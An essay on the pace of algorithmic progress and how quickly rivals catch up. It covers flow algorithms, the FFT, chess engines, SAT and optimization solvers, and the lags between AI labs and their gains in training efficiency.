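No complete program was written until 2025, and it used a different method. In *Combinatorial Maximum Flow via Weighted Push-Relabel on Shortcut Graphs*, Bernstein, Blikstad and colleagues (2025) say they believe theirs is the first full implementation of any maximum-flow method that provably beats m√n, where n is the number of junctions and m the number of links. Their bound is about n² log¹⁹ n. On a dense network, where m is close to n², this in effect replaces √n with log¹⁹ n. For a million junctions, that factor rises from 1,000 to about 5 × 10²⁴, and the new bound becomes smaller than the old one only at around 10⁹⁰ junctions.

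They call the program "not at all practical" and wrote it to show that the whole method fits into code of reasonable length. In slides for a talk with the same title, Blikstad, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) report that it solved a network of two junctions in well under a second but was still running on a network of three. With slightly inaccurate settings, it solves a network of about 50 junctions and 1,000 pipes in a second.

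A year later, Schätzle, Meierhans and colleagues (2026) made modest progress in *A Practical Combinatorial Interior Point Method for Minimum-Cost Flow*. They kept the core ideas of the 2022 method but used practical data structures and rules found by experiment. They compared their solver with two established ones from the software library LEMON, one of them a version of simplex for networks. Across twelve families of test networks, their solver scaled about as well as the LEMON solvers on five and better on two. In one family, its running time grew as m^1.04 and LEMON's as m^1.48.

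The new solver scales better, but it could still be slower on a given network. If it were ten times slower on some network in that family, it would catch up only on one about 190 times larger. That is still remarkable compared with a theoretical crossover size that has millions of digits, and programmers achieved it by replacing the parts of the algorithm that the proof needs with parts that work in practice. The theory is also getting simpler. *A Simpler and Faster Min-Cost Flow Solver via Min-Ratio Cycles* (Kyng, Meierhans and colleagues, 2026) removes several steps from the search for loops.

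### The fast Fourier transform

Some algorithms do bring practical gains at once, as the fast Fourier transform (FFT) did. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound or an earthquake recording, into its frequencies. Computing it directly takes about N² operations for N measurements. The FFT splits the measurements into two halves, transforms each half, and combines the results with about N further operations. Repeating this down to single measurements takes about log₂ N rounds, so the total is about N log₂ N operations. For 1,000 measurements, that is about a hundred times fewer than the direct method.

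Cooley (1987), in *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm*, recalls that the physicist Richard Garwin brought him the idea for the algorithm in late 1963, from notes made while talking to the statistician John Tukey. Cooley, then at IBM, gave it a little less priority than his own research until Garwin's repeated phone calls persuaded him to work on it. People were asking for copies of his program before he and Tukey published their paper in April 1965. An early user tried it on 2,048 measurements of an earthquake and got the expected speed-up. The results were also more accurate than the usual method's, because fewer operations meant fewer rounding errors. By 1967 IBM's acoustics manager was hosting a workshop on the algorithm for about a hundred people, including heart surgeons and oceanographers.

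At N = 1,000 the FFT saves 99 percent of the work, while one level of Strassen's method saves about 12 percent of the operations on a matrix of that size and may save no time. The FFT also didn't have to compete with a well-tuned alternative. New devices were converting voltages into hundreds of thousands of numbers a second, and engineers at MIT had methods for processing speech and images that needed faster transforms. IBM considered patenting the FFT but put it in the public domain, so anyone could use it for free, whereas AT&T kept Karmarkar's work to itself.

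But the FFT's practical gains came quickly only if measured from the 1960s. Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out the essentials in the early nineteenth century. In 1942 Gordon Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos published a version for hand calculation, which took 10 minutes for 8 coefficients and 140 minutes for 64. If the time had grown with the square of the number of coefficients, 64 would have taken over ten hours. The method already saved time at sizes people could manage by hand, so a high crossover point can't explain why it was neglected.

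Cooley blames poor communication, since few numerical analysts read the journal. He also blames a difference in outlook. Danielson and Lanczos valued the method partly as a check on errors and remarked that one could apply it "twice or three times", apparently without thinking of a machine that would keep applying it indefinitely. The National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2019) credits Cooley with working out the indexing and storage that made a widely usable program possible.

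### When the gain shows up

Theoretical results advanced sharply in 1969, 1979, 2002 and 2022, but measured running times changed little in those years. Where practical gains came, they took years, because either problems had to grow past the crossover, as with the number field sieve, or programmers had to lower it. Steady improvement in measured performance is therefore poor evidence that the ideas behind it arrived steadily.

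The delay also means that unused theory can accumulate until somebody uses a lot of it at once, as Rothberg and Gu did for CPLEX 6.5 with cutting planes that went back to the 1950s. Cooley thought papers from before electronic computers were worth searching for more ideas like the FFT, since people who calculated by hand had good reason to look for shortcuts. Nobody knows how much of the theory that is unused today will prove usable. The ellipsoid method is still not a competitive way to solve linear programs after more than forty years. These cases are also famous, so they can't show how long the delay typically is.

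## Whether software improved more smoothly than hardware

Grace concluded that algorithms mostly improve in small steps. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* covers far more algorithms and concludes nearly the opposite, that hardware improved smoothly while algorithms made large but rare gains. The two studies disagree mostly because they measured different things.

### Steps in 113 algorithm families

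Sherry and Thompson went through 57 textbooks from eleven areas of computing and found 113 problems that the textbook authors thought important enough to discuss. They traced the history of each problem's algorithms, using more than 1,137 research papers, and found an average of eight algorithms per problem, or "family".

On average, only 1.44 of those eight count as improvements on the first algorithm, meaning that their worst-case running time grows more slowly with the size of the problem. By this standard, about half the families improved little or not at all. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, because the first algorithm took exponential time and a later one didn't. For example, finding the best search tree for a set of data took exponential time until 1971, when Donald Knuth reduced it to about n³ steps and two other researchers reduced it to about n log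 n.

How the families compare with hardware depends on the size of the problem:

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly gain of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

These yearly rates average each step over the decades around it. A family that became a thousand times faster in one step and did not otherwise improve over a fifty-year period gets a rate of 15 percent a year.

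The graph for an algorithm family can't be smooth when it records only one or two improvements in up to eighty years. It is a flat line with one or two vertical steps, whatever programmers did in the meantime. The 43,500-fold speedup of CPLEX on Grötschel's planning model wouldn't appear on it, because the underlying method was still the simplex method of 1947. The gains SAT solvers have made since the early 1990s wouldn't appear either, because their worst case is still exponential, and Sherry and Thompson don't count a change from one exponential time to another as an improvement.

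The opposite error is to count improvements that no user noticed. To check for this, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the number of operations, including constant factors, for 65 percent of the algorithm families. The constants had not grown systematically. But they worked mostly from published outlines of the algorithms, which don't include the time spent moving data that slows Strassen's method.

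Their collection also looks less jumpy as a whole than family by family. It contains 163 improvements since 1940, or about two a year.

### What the hardware line measures

Sherry and Thompson measured hardware progress using SPECint scores from 1978 to 2017. SPECint is a standard test that times processors on a set of ordinary programs and combines the results. Chip designers raised those scores in many ways, including smaller transistors and better layouts, so the comparison is between individual algorithmic ideas and the combined effect of many hardware improvements. MIT News repeats the contrast between smooth hardware progress and stepwise algorithmic progress without this qualification.

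Hardware improved smoothly, but that didn't make it predictable over long periods. Its yearly gain fell from 59 percent in Bixby's figures to 16 percent in those of Koch and his co-authors. Over sixteen years, the earlier rate would have produced a 1,600-fold gain, while the later rate gives about 11-fold. Even allowing for differences between the two tests, a trend with no jumps by AI Impacts' measure can badly mislead a forecaster, because the measure counts only sudden gains. Hanson's point that a few tightly coordinated companies make chips might explain why hardware improved so evenly, but that coordination didn't prevent the slowdown.

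Other physical technologies are irregular from year to year too. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models the costs of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift. In such a model, costs fall each year by an average percentage plus or minus a random amount, starting from wherever the previous year ended. The expected fall over T years grows in proportion to T, but if the random amounts are independent, the typical deviation from it grows only with the square root of T. Over 25 years, the expected fall is 25 times as large as over one year and the typical deviation only five times as large, so a long record looks much straighter than a short one.

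### Jumps in 38 other trends

AI Impacts looked for large jumps in 38 trends, mostly in physical technologies. It found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, including 39 equal to at least a hundred years. Most of these departed from trends that were too noisy or sparse to be sure about. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, a long-range German gun from the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor from 1987.

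The jumps were concentrated in one kind of trend:

| Kind of trend | Trends | Jumps of 10+ years | Jumps of 100+ years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of ships | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| A physical quantity, such as the intensity of light | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Solver times and chess ratings most resemble the third kind, since they come close to measuring what the developers are trying to achieve. None of the six trends of that kind had a large jump, though six is a small sample. Features jump more, perhaps because people only occasionally have a reason to improve them. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) suggests that the German gun, which fired shells 25 miles high when the previous known record was about one mile, may have been feasible for some time before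 it was built. It was inaccurate, carried a small payload and was meant to frighten Parisians.

The choice of measure also matters within one technology. The 1858 telegraph cable put the speed of a short message across the Atlantic 2,085 years ahead of its trend. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The total capacity of transatlantic cables, perhaps the measure in the survey most similar to computing hardware, never jumped ten or more years ahead of its trend between 1956 and 2018.

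Neither of the survey's AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a ten-year jump, though the image-recognition trend covers only three annual contests. The longer records of SAT, LP and MIP solvers, chess and Go programs and factoring contain no clear hundred-year jump either. This is weak evidence that software improves more smoothly than physical technology, because large robust jumps occurred in AI Impacts' trends only about once per thousand years of record, and the six software records cover roughly 200 years combined. If software were as jumpy as those physical trends, there would still be about an 80 percent chance of finding no such jump in these records.

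### Software steps in years of progress

The table gives the main software steps on the same scale, as years ahead of the earlier trend.

| Step | What the trend measures | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| SIKE attack, 2022 | Cost of breaking one scheme | No earlier progress to compare |
| Discrete logarithms, 2013–14 | Largest problem solved | 20 or 120 |
| GRASP on one SAT problem, 1996 | Time for that problem | 44 |
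| AlphaGo, 2016 | Rating of the best program | 10 |
| CPLEX 6.5, 1998 | Average over many planning problems | 3 to 14 |
| RSA records, September 2026 | Largest number factored | 5 |
| SAT competitions, 2009–11 | Average over 51 problems | 4 |
| Stockfish 12, 2020 | Rating on fixed hardware | 2 to 4 |
| Rybka 3, 2008 | Rating, less the gain from hardware | under 2 |
| AlphaZero at chess, 2017 | Rating | 1 |

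The ranges come from different choices of trend.

The two SAT rows show that the result depends heavily on what the trend measures. On the single problem, GRASP was about 15,500 times faster than POSIT two years earlier, a gain that would have taken 46 years at the average rate of the 2007–2011 competitions. This comparison uses a later trend because the problem had no earlier one. Marques-Silva had also picked the problem to show fast progress. The average over 51 problems also improved sharply between 2009 and 2011, but those two years brought only about six years' worth of gains at the previous rate.

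Thresholds can create a jump where the underlying progress is gradual. Grace gives the example of the transatlantic speed record. If the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had been able to cross the ocean, its speed would have put it only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But planes couldn't fly that far until 1919, by which time they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared in the record in one day. Missiles had to produce a jump, because a missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to coast across the Atlantic, and the fastest plane in the record managed 288. Grace points out that anyone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump.

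Time limits have the same effect in software. If a solver's time on some problem falls from 25 hours to 23, a test with a 24-hour limit records the problem as going from unsolvable to solvable. The annual Go challenge changed its handicap only in steps of two stones, so some of the unevenness in its results was due to the rules.

### How averages hide steps

A small simulation shows why averages are so much smoother than their parts. Suppose that each of ten problems has one chance in ten each year of becoming ten times faster to solve, and otherwise stays the same. The decimals of π can serve as dice. Each problem gets one digit a year, and a 0 means a tenfold speedup. The first hundred decimals cover ten years:

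| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that became faster | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Four of the ten problems never improve, four improve tenfold and two improve a hundredfold. The geometric average is flat for three years and then rises by 26 percent every year except the eighth, when it rises by 58 percent, although no single problem ever improves by 26 percent. With a thousand problems instead of ten, the average would rise by between 23 and 29 percent in about two-thirds of years.

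How smooth progress looks depends on how the results are averaged. Solving times in the SAT competitions ranged over about six orders of magnitude, so the total time would have depended almost entirely on the slowest problems, and a sudden improvement on one of them could have changed it noticeably. Grace instead gave every problem equal weight.

The simulation also assumes that the problems improve independently. If one idea speeds up all of them tenfold, the average jumps tenfold too, however many problems it covers. Roughly this happened with CPLEX 6.5, whose cutting planes helped on a wide range of models. A smooth average is therefore evidence that different ideas helped different problems at different times, but we can infer little from it about how much each idea helped.

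Language models may have had one sudden improvement that helped in general. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models using the older LSTM design and the transformer, which largely replaced it after 2017. The transformer needed 8 to 29 times less computation to reach the same accuracy, with larger savings at higher accuracy. Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2017, the advantage is about 77-fold. They estimate that training became 2.1 times more efficient each year from 2012 to 2023, so the switch was worth about six years of average progress. That average includes the switch itself, so the earlier trend was presumably slower and the switch was worth more years of it. Most of the other changes they tested gained less than a factor of two each, and they describe the pattern as more punctuated than smooth. The 77-fold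 figure is uncertain because the largest models they trained had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers).

### Whether breakthroughs come before a problem matters

Chess may also be an unusually smooth example. In the comments on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, one reader accused Christiano of selection bias, arguing that if people are still making progress on a problem after decades of work, that progress must have been unusually slow. On other problems, a single paper has reduced the computation needed by 20 orders of magnitude.

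Christiano replied that he knew of very few such cases among problems anyone cared about, because researchers had found the breakthroughs before the problems mattered. He agreed that work on board games started early because they have an obvious simple approach, and he thought the same was true of SAT solving and factoring.

The maximum subarray problem fits his claim well. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a method that took n³ steps, and by 1982 a method existed that took only n. For a million numbers, this cut the number of steps by a factor of a trillion in five years. Biologists now use the faster method, which was found well before they had long genomes to run it on. No later breakthrough of that kind is possible, because any program has to read all the numbers at least once. Such limits are one reason to expect the largest gains early in a problem's history.

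The timing of improvements across the 113 families is also consistent with the claim. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the families known by then, and the share fell in later decades, even though far more people were using computers. But Sherry and Thompson suggest other possible reasons for the decline, such as researchers turning to approximate methods. A proper test would require knowing when each problem began to matter, which nobody has recorded.

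Cryptography provides the clearest counterexamples to smooth progress in software. MD5 was already in wide use when Wang's team cut the computation needed to find a collision by a factor of about 30 million, and SIKE had reached the fourth round of a government contest when it was broken. But designers choose problems for cryptography because nobody has found a fast way to solve them, so any breakthrough has to come after that choice.

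Outside cryptography, the late breakthroughs were smaller. Engineers were already waiting for faster transforms when the FFT gave them a hundredfold gain in the 1960s, and airlines and manufacturers had used planning software for decades before CPLEX 6.5 made it ten times faster. So Christiano's claim holds up fairly well for gains of 20 orders of magnitude, but it doesn't rule out sudden gains of one or two orders. Even a tenfold gain equals almost seven years of hardware progress if computers double in speed every two years.

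The reader's objection is right about algorithms in general, since steady improvement is not typical of the 113 families. Chess and SAT solving still have competitions because nobody has settled them, while a problem settled by one breakthrough stops producing records. This bias makes chess a poor guide to most algorithms, but it may make chess a better guide to AI, which also has a long and unfinished history. Even so, a jump can follow a long period of steady progress, as it did in Go with AlphaGo.

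## How long a lead from better software lasts

A steady rate of improvement across a field doesn't rule out one program staying ahead for years. Chess programs improved by about 50 rating points a year for decades, but from around the end of 2005 until 2010 the strongest was always a version of Rybka. To assess the risk of one AI developer outrunning the rest, we therefore need to know the replication lag, the time between one group's software advance and a rival matching its performance. This lag depends largely on how the advance spreads.

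### How an advance spreads

A published method can spread slowly, because others have to read the paper and work out whatever it omits. Engineers took up the fast Fourier transform within two years of Cooley and Tukey's 1965 paper, but a 1942 version had reached almost nobody who could use it. Open code removes most of the work of reconstructing a method from a paper. A rival can run the code the same day, although fitting it into a different program takes time and the licence may forbid using it in a closed product.

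Rivals can reverse engineer a program that customers run on their own machines. A skilled programmer can turn a chess engine's machine code back into something readable, though this takes a lot of work. Nobody can do this to an AI model that customers reach only over the internet, because rivals never get a copy.

Staff who change jobs take their knowledge with them, though contracts can restrict them and they usually have to write the new program from scratch. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that people also move to the leading companies, which pay more. Leaders can learn from their rivals too, so the movement of staff and ideas closes a gap less than one might expect.

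A company can also train its own model on a rival model's answers, a practice loosely called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its own model R1 into smaller models using about 800,000 examples. R1 answered 71.5 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 62.1 percent for a distilled model with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 percent for one with 1.5 billion, so very small models lose much of the ability. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude. A developer can make it harder for rivals to distill its best models by offering them only to selected customers.

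Finally, rivals may work out an advance for themselves, and they try harder once they know it is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its debut, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built a program that scored about 80 percent on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.

### Chess engines

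Rybka's author, Vasik Rajlich, sold the engine without its source code. In 2009 anonymous programmers posted the code of an engine called Ippolit, which Rajlich said they had made by reverse-engineering Rybka 3. Houdini overtook Rybka in 2010, and its author acknowledged taking many ideas from Ippolit and related engines. In 2011 the International Computer Games Association disqualified Rybka from its world championships after concluding, despite Rajlich's denial, that he had copied from Fruit, an engine whose code had been public since 2005.

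The chess engine Rybka stayed on top for longer than rivals needed to match any one version, because its developer, Rajlich, kept releasing stronger ones. Rivals took about two years to match the last big improvement, Rybka 3, released in August 2008.

DeepMind described AlphaZero in December 2017 but released neither the program nor its trained network. Within weeks, volunteers started an open version, Leela Chess Zero, and used their own computers to generate practice games for it. Leela beat Stockfish in the final of a major engine championship in May 2019, about seventeen months after DeepMind's paper. Because the paper had made the main idea public, much of the delay probably came from the computing needed for training and from working out the implementation details.

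The small neural network that Stockfish now uses took longer to reach chess. Yu Nasu published the design for shogi programs in a Japanese paper in 2018, and Stockfish adopted it in August 2020. The design spread fast once chess programmers had seen the gain, and the commercial engine Komodo had a version with a similar network by November.

### Solvers

Competitions for SAT solvers encourage copying. The main contest requires entrants to publish their source code, and newcomers could already build on MiniSat, a clean and simple program. Kissat won in 2020. The next year a French team won with a modified Kissat that could switch between two rules for choosing the next guess. In the SAT Museum's tests, the modified version solved only slightly more problems than the original. A rival who starts from the leader's code needs only a small improvement to win, so a team can't stay ahead for long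 unless it keeps improving its solver.

Companies that sell optimization software keep their code secret, but their employees can leave and start competitors. Rothberg and Gu, who had built the tenfold improvement in CPLEX 6.5, founded Gurobi with Bixby in 2008. Its first version, released in 2009, roughly matched CPLEX 11.0 from 2007. The founders had to write new code, but they already knew which ideas worked.

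Chinese companies entered the market much later. According to Huang and colleagues, Cardinal Operations first released COPT in May 2019, Alibaba released MindOpt in August 2020 and Huawei released OptVerse in September 2021. Each took first place on a public LP benchmark when it appeared. COPT couldn't handle whole-number variables until May 2021, but it now leads the main MIP benchmark, with two Huawei solvers behind it.

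Two of the survey's authors have worked on COPT and MindOpt. The MIP ranking is less impressive than it looks because CPLEX, Xpress and Gurobi have all withdrawn from those tests. The LP result is stronger because Gurobi was still taking part when the newcomers first led. COPT arrived 31 years after the first version of CPLEX, but its developers had not spent all that time trying to catch up. The lag after an original advance can be much longer than the time a serious rival takes to match it.

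### From o1 to R1

AI has more precise dates. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of more than fifty tests into one score for each model. In September 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI revealed little about the training. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers the model learned in training. These are the release dates and scores in Epoch AI's list:

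| Model | Released | Score | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 | No |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | Yes |

Open-weight models lagged by one, four or seven months, depending on what counts as catching up. R1 came out five weeks after the full o1 but scored three points lower. It beat o1-preview, which was then four months old. The first open-weight model in the list to outscore the full o1 was Alibaba's Qwen3, seven months after o1.

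These dates may not show how long OpenAI had the method to itself. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced it about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1, long before Anthropic sold a model that used it. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make its head start longer.

Rivals took longer to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of March 2023. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, the first open-weight model to match it, Meta's largest Llama 3, came more than a year later. The two models were released sixteen months apart.

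### The open-weight lag

From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Epoch used a lenient test, counting an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed one in at least 5 percent of estimates made from random samples of the results. If the open model simply has to score higher, the lag is six months. Six months seems closer to the truth, because the average gap was eight points, or nearly seven months of progress at the leading models' usual pace of 14 points a year.

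Lags in hacking ability matter because they give defenders time to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more recent estimates, and the table puts them beside the others:

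| What the tests measure | Period | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
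| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The tests differ too much to show whether the lag is growing. AISI adds that it can't use its result to predict how soon open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

The general figures are probably too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't practise on, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may not be real, because people who run private tests often rent the open models from outside providers, which may serve a degraded version. The figures also leave out some of the best closed models, because their developers haven't released them.

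### Seven weeks at the top

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was o1's, at 98 days. Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score, however small, as a change of leader, so some of the short leads may be statistical noise.

But a company can stay ahead much longer than any of its models, as Rajlich did in chess. Eight of the 17 new leaders in Epoch AI's list were OpenAI models that replaced other OpenAI models. OpenAI held first place three times for six to seven months each, from September 2024 to March 2025, April to November 2025, and December 2025 to June 2026. Google's two leads in between lasted about two and three weeks. Over the whole period from February 2024, OpenAI had the top model on about 80 percent of days.

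The lead was often too small to matter in practice. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place from OpenAI in June 2026 by less than one point, when each score was uncertain by about three points either way. The gap between countries has been wider. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months, according to Epoch AI.

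### Months and capability

In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key tests. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited K3 as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink, but the model scored five points below the leader on Epoch's index, a level OpenAI had passed four months earlier. Amodei was also talking about hacking rather than general ability, and Epoch's October estimate of the lag for open-weight models is at the lower end of his range.

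Most published lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which is a forecast and could be much longer. On another index, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model 3.4 months older, while the best closed model scored 60 (yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*). The 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long an open model will take to reach 60.

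The size of a lead in capability is roughly its length in time multiplied by the rate of progress. On Epoch's index, models without reasoning improved by about 6 points a year, while the overall leaders have improved by 14 a year since reasoning models arrived. A four-month lead is therefore 2 points at the slower rate and almost 5 at the faster one. If the lag halves while progress becomes twice as fast, the gap in capability stays the same.

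A six-month lead is worth more when software improves faster. Mixed-integer programming (MIP) solvers, which are used for planning, improved by about 22 percent a year, so a six-month lead was worth about 10 percent. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that AI training has become about 2.1 times more efficient each year, so a six-month lead is worth about 45 percent. If AI that speeds up its own research made progress ten times faster, six months would bring five years of progress at the current rate, and the lead would be worth a factor of about 40. Rivals might then be much further behind even if they copied each advance as quickly as before.

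### What could lengthen a lead

Copying a rival's methods doesn't remove its advantage in computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. If both sides learn a method that halves the computing needed, the ratio is still over ten to one. Some methods, such as the transformer, help the side with more computing power more. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day it was released might need three months to train a new model that uses it.

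Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising way for the poorer companies to keep up, and guesses that it reduces the computing they need several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The gap in capability has stayed fairly constant so far, which Epoch tentatively attributes to a fairly constant gap in computing. It thinks American data centres and export controls on chips could widen both gaps in the near term. Such a lead would come from hardware, and chess engines and SAT solvers offer little guidance on it because their developers could mostly work on ordinary computers.

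Secrecy could make a lead last longer. Rivals in all the cases above knew that somebody had made an advance, and they could usually try the product. When rivals didn't know, they took much longer to catch up. Clifford Cocks, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out essentially the RSA encryption scheme in 1973, four years before its public inventors, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. IBM's cipher designers knew by 1974 of a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis, which academics rediscovered and published only in 1990.

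An AI developer that used its best model only for its own research could prevent rivals from distilling it and leave them unaware of what was possible. But it would lose sales that help pay for its computers, and its employees could still talk or leave. When rivals could see an advance, they lagged by a few months to two years in most of the cases, with AI towards the lower end. That range is a poor guide to advances that a developer never reveals.

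## How closely AI training resembles these domains

AI developers usually match one another's advances within months, at least as quickly as chess programmers did. It is harder to tell whether AI software improves at a similar pace to SAT solvers and chess engines, and for similar reasons. A time-leap test of SAT solvers needs only two computers and some time, but the equivalent for AI would require training old designs at modern scale, at enormous cost. Researchers therefore work mostly from models that developers have already trained.

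### Less training for the same score

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to fit examples, and researchers measure the work by counting arithmetic operations. To measure software progress, they choose a test score and calculate how much less training computation newer models need to reach it. If one model needs 10²⁴ operations and a model released a year later needs 10²³, software has become ten times more efficient. The gain may come from better training data as well as better algorithms.

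*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* gives an early estimate based on AlexNet, the program that won the 2012 image-recognition contest for Hinton's team. By 2019, matching AlexNet's score took 44 times less training computation, an improvement of about 72 percent a year. According to the paper, this may greatly understate progress, because the estimate covers only the period after a program first reached that score. Much older methods might have needed an astronomical amount of computation to reach it. The same difficulty arises with planning problems that old solvers never finished.

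Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the computation needed for image recognition halved every nine months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models, or roughly a threefold efficiency gain each year, based on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. That study covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

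### Why recent estimates run from 3 to 60

Newer estimates are mostly higher and much further apart. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3x to 60x a year.

One obstacle is that a test stops being informative once most models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. Each model has an ability and each test a difficulty, and a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. They then related ability C to training computation F:

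C = k ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed to reach the same ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The central values are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, so the computation needed falls about sixfold a year.

The weak point is k. Estimating it requires models that differ in size but share the same algorithms and data, and Ho and his co-authors had only three such families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. The three families imply gains of about 4, 5 and 20 times a year. Allowing for statistical error within each family widens the range to between 1 (no progress) and 50. Ho and his co-authors distrust the family behind the highest figure but had no strong reason to leave it out.

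MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several ability levels, the author drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training computation than any before them. The median line shows the computation needed falling 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgment shows it falling about 60-fold. These figures measure catch-up progress, which is how fast the computation needed to reach an already achieved level falls. The author's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

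Trend lines fitted to only a few data points can give absurd rates of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that this rate, continued for a year, would multiply training efficiency by 5¹², or over 200 million. A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also thought its figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests.

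Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, also inflates catch-up figures. DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's ability with 3 percent of the training computation. The 3 percent excludes the computation used to train BERT itself.

The 2024 study also treated all developers' software as equally good at any given time. Some developers have better methods than others, which can bias the result in either direction. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, compared such estimates with experiments that keep the algorithms fixed. The comparison suggests that the estimates understate the effect of larger datasets and therefore overstate the effect of newer software. Whitfill's first-pass correction makes the rate nine times slower, which would reduce a threefold annual gain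 to a gain of about 13 percent.

| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Ability across 38 tests | 6× | 1–50× |
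| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (forecast) |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10× | 2–50× |

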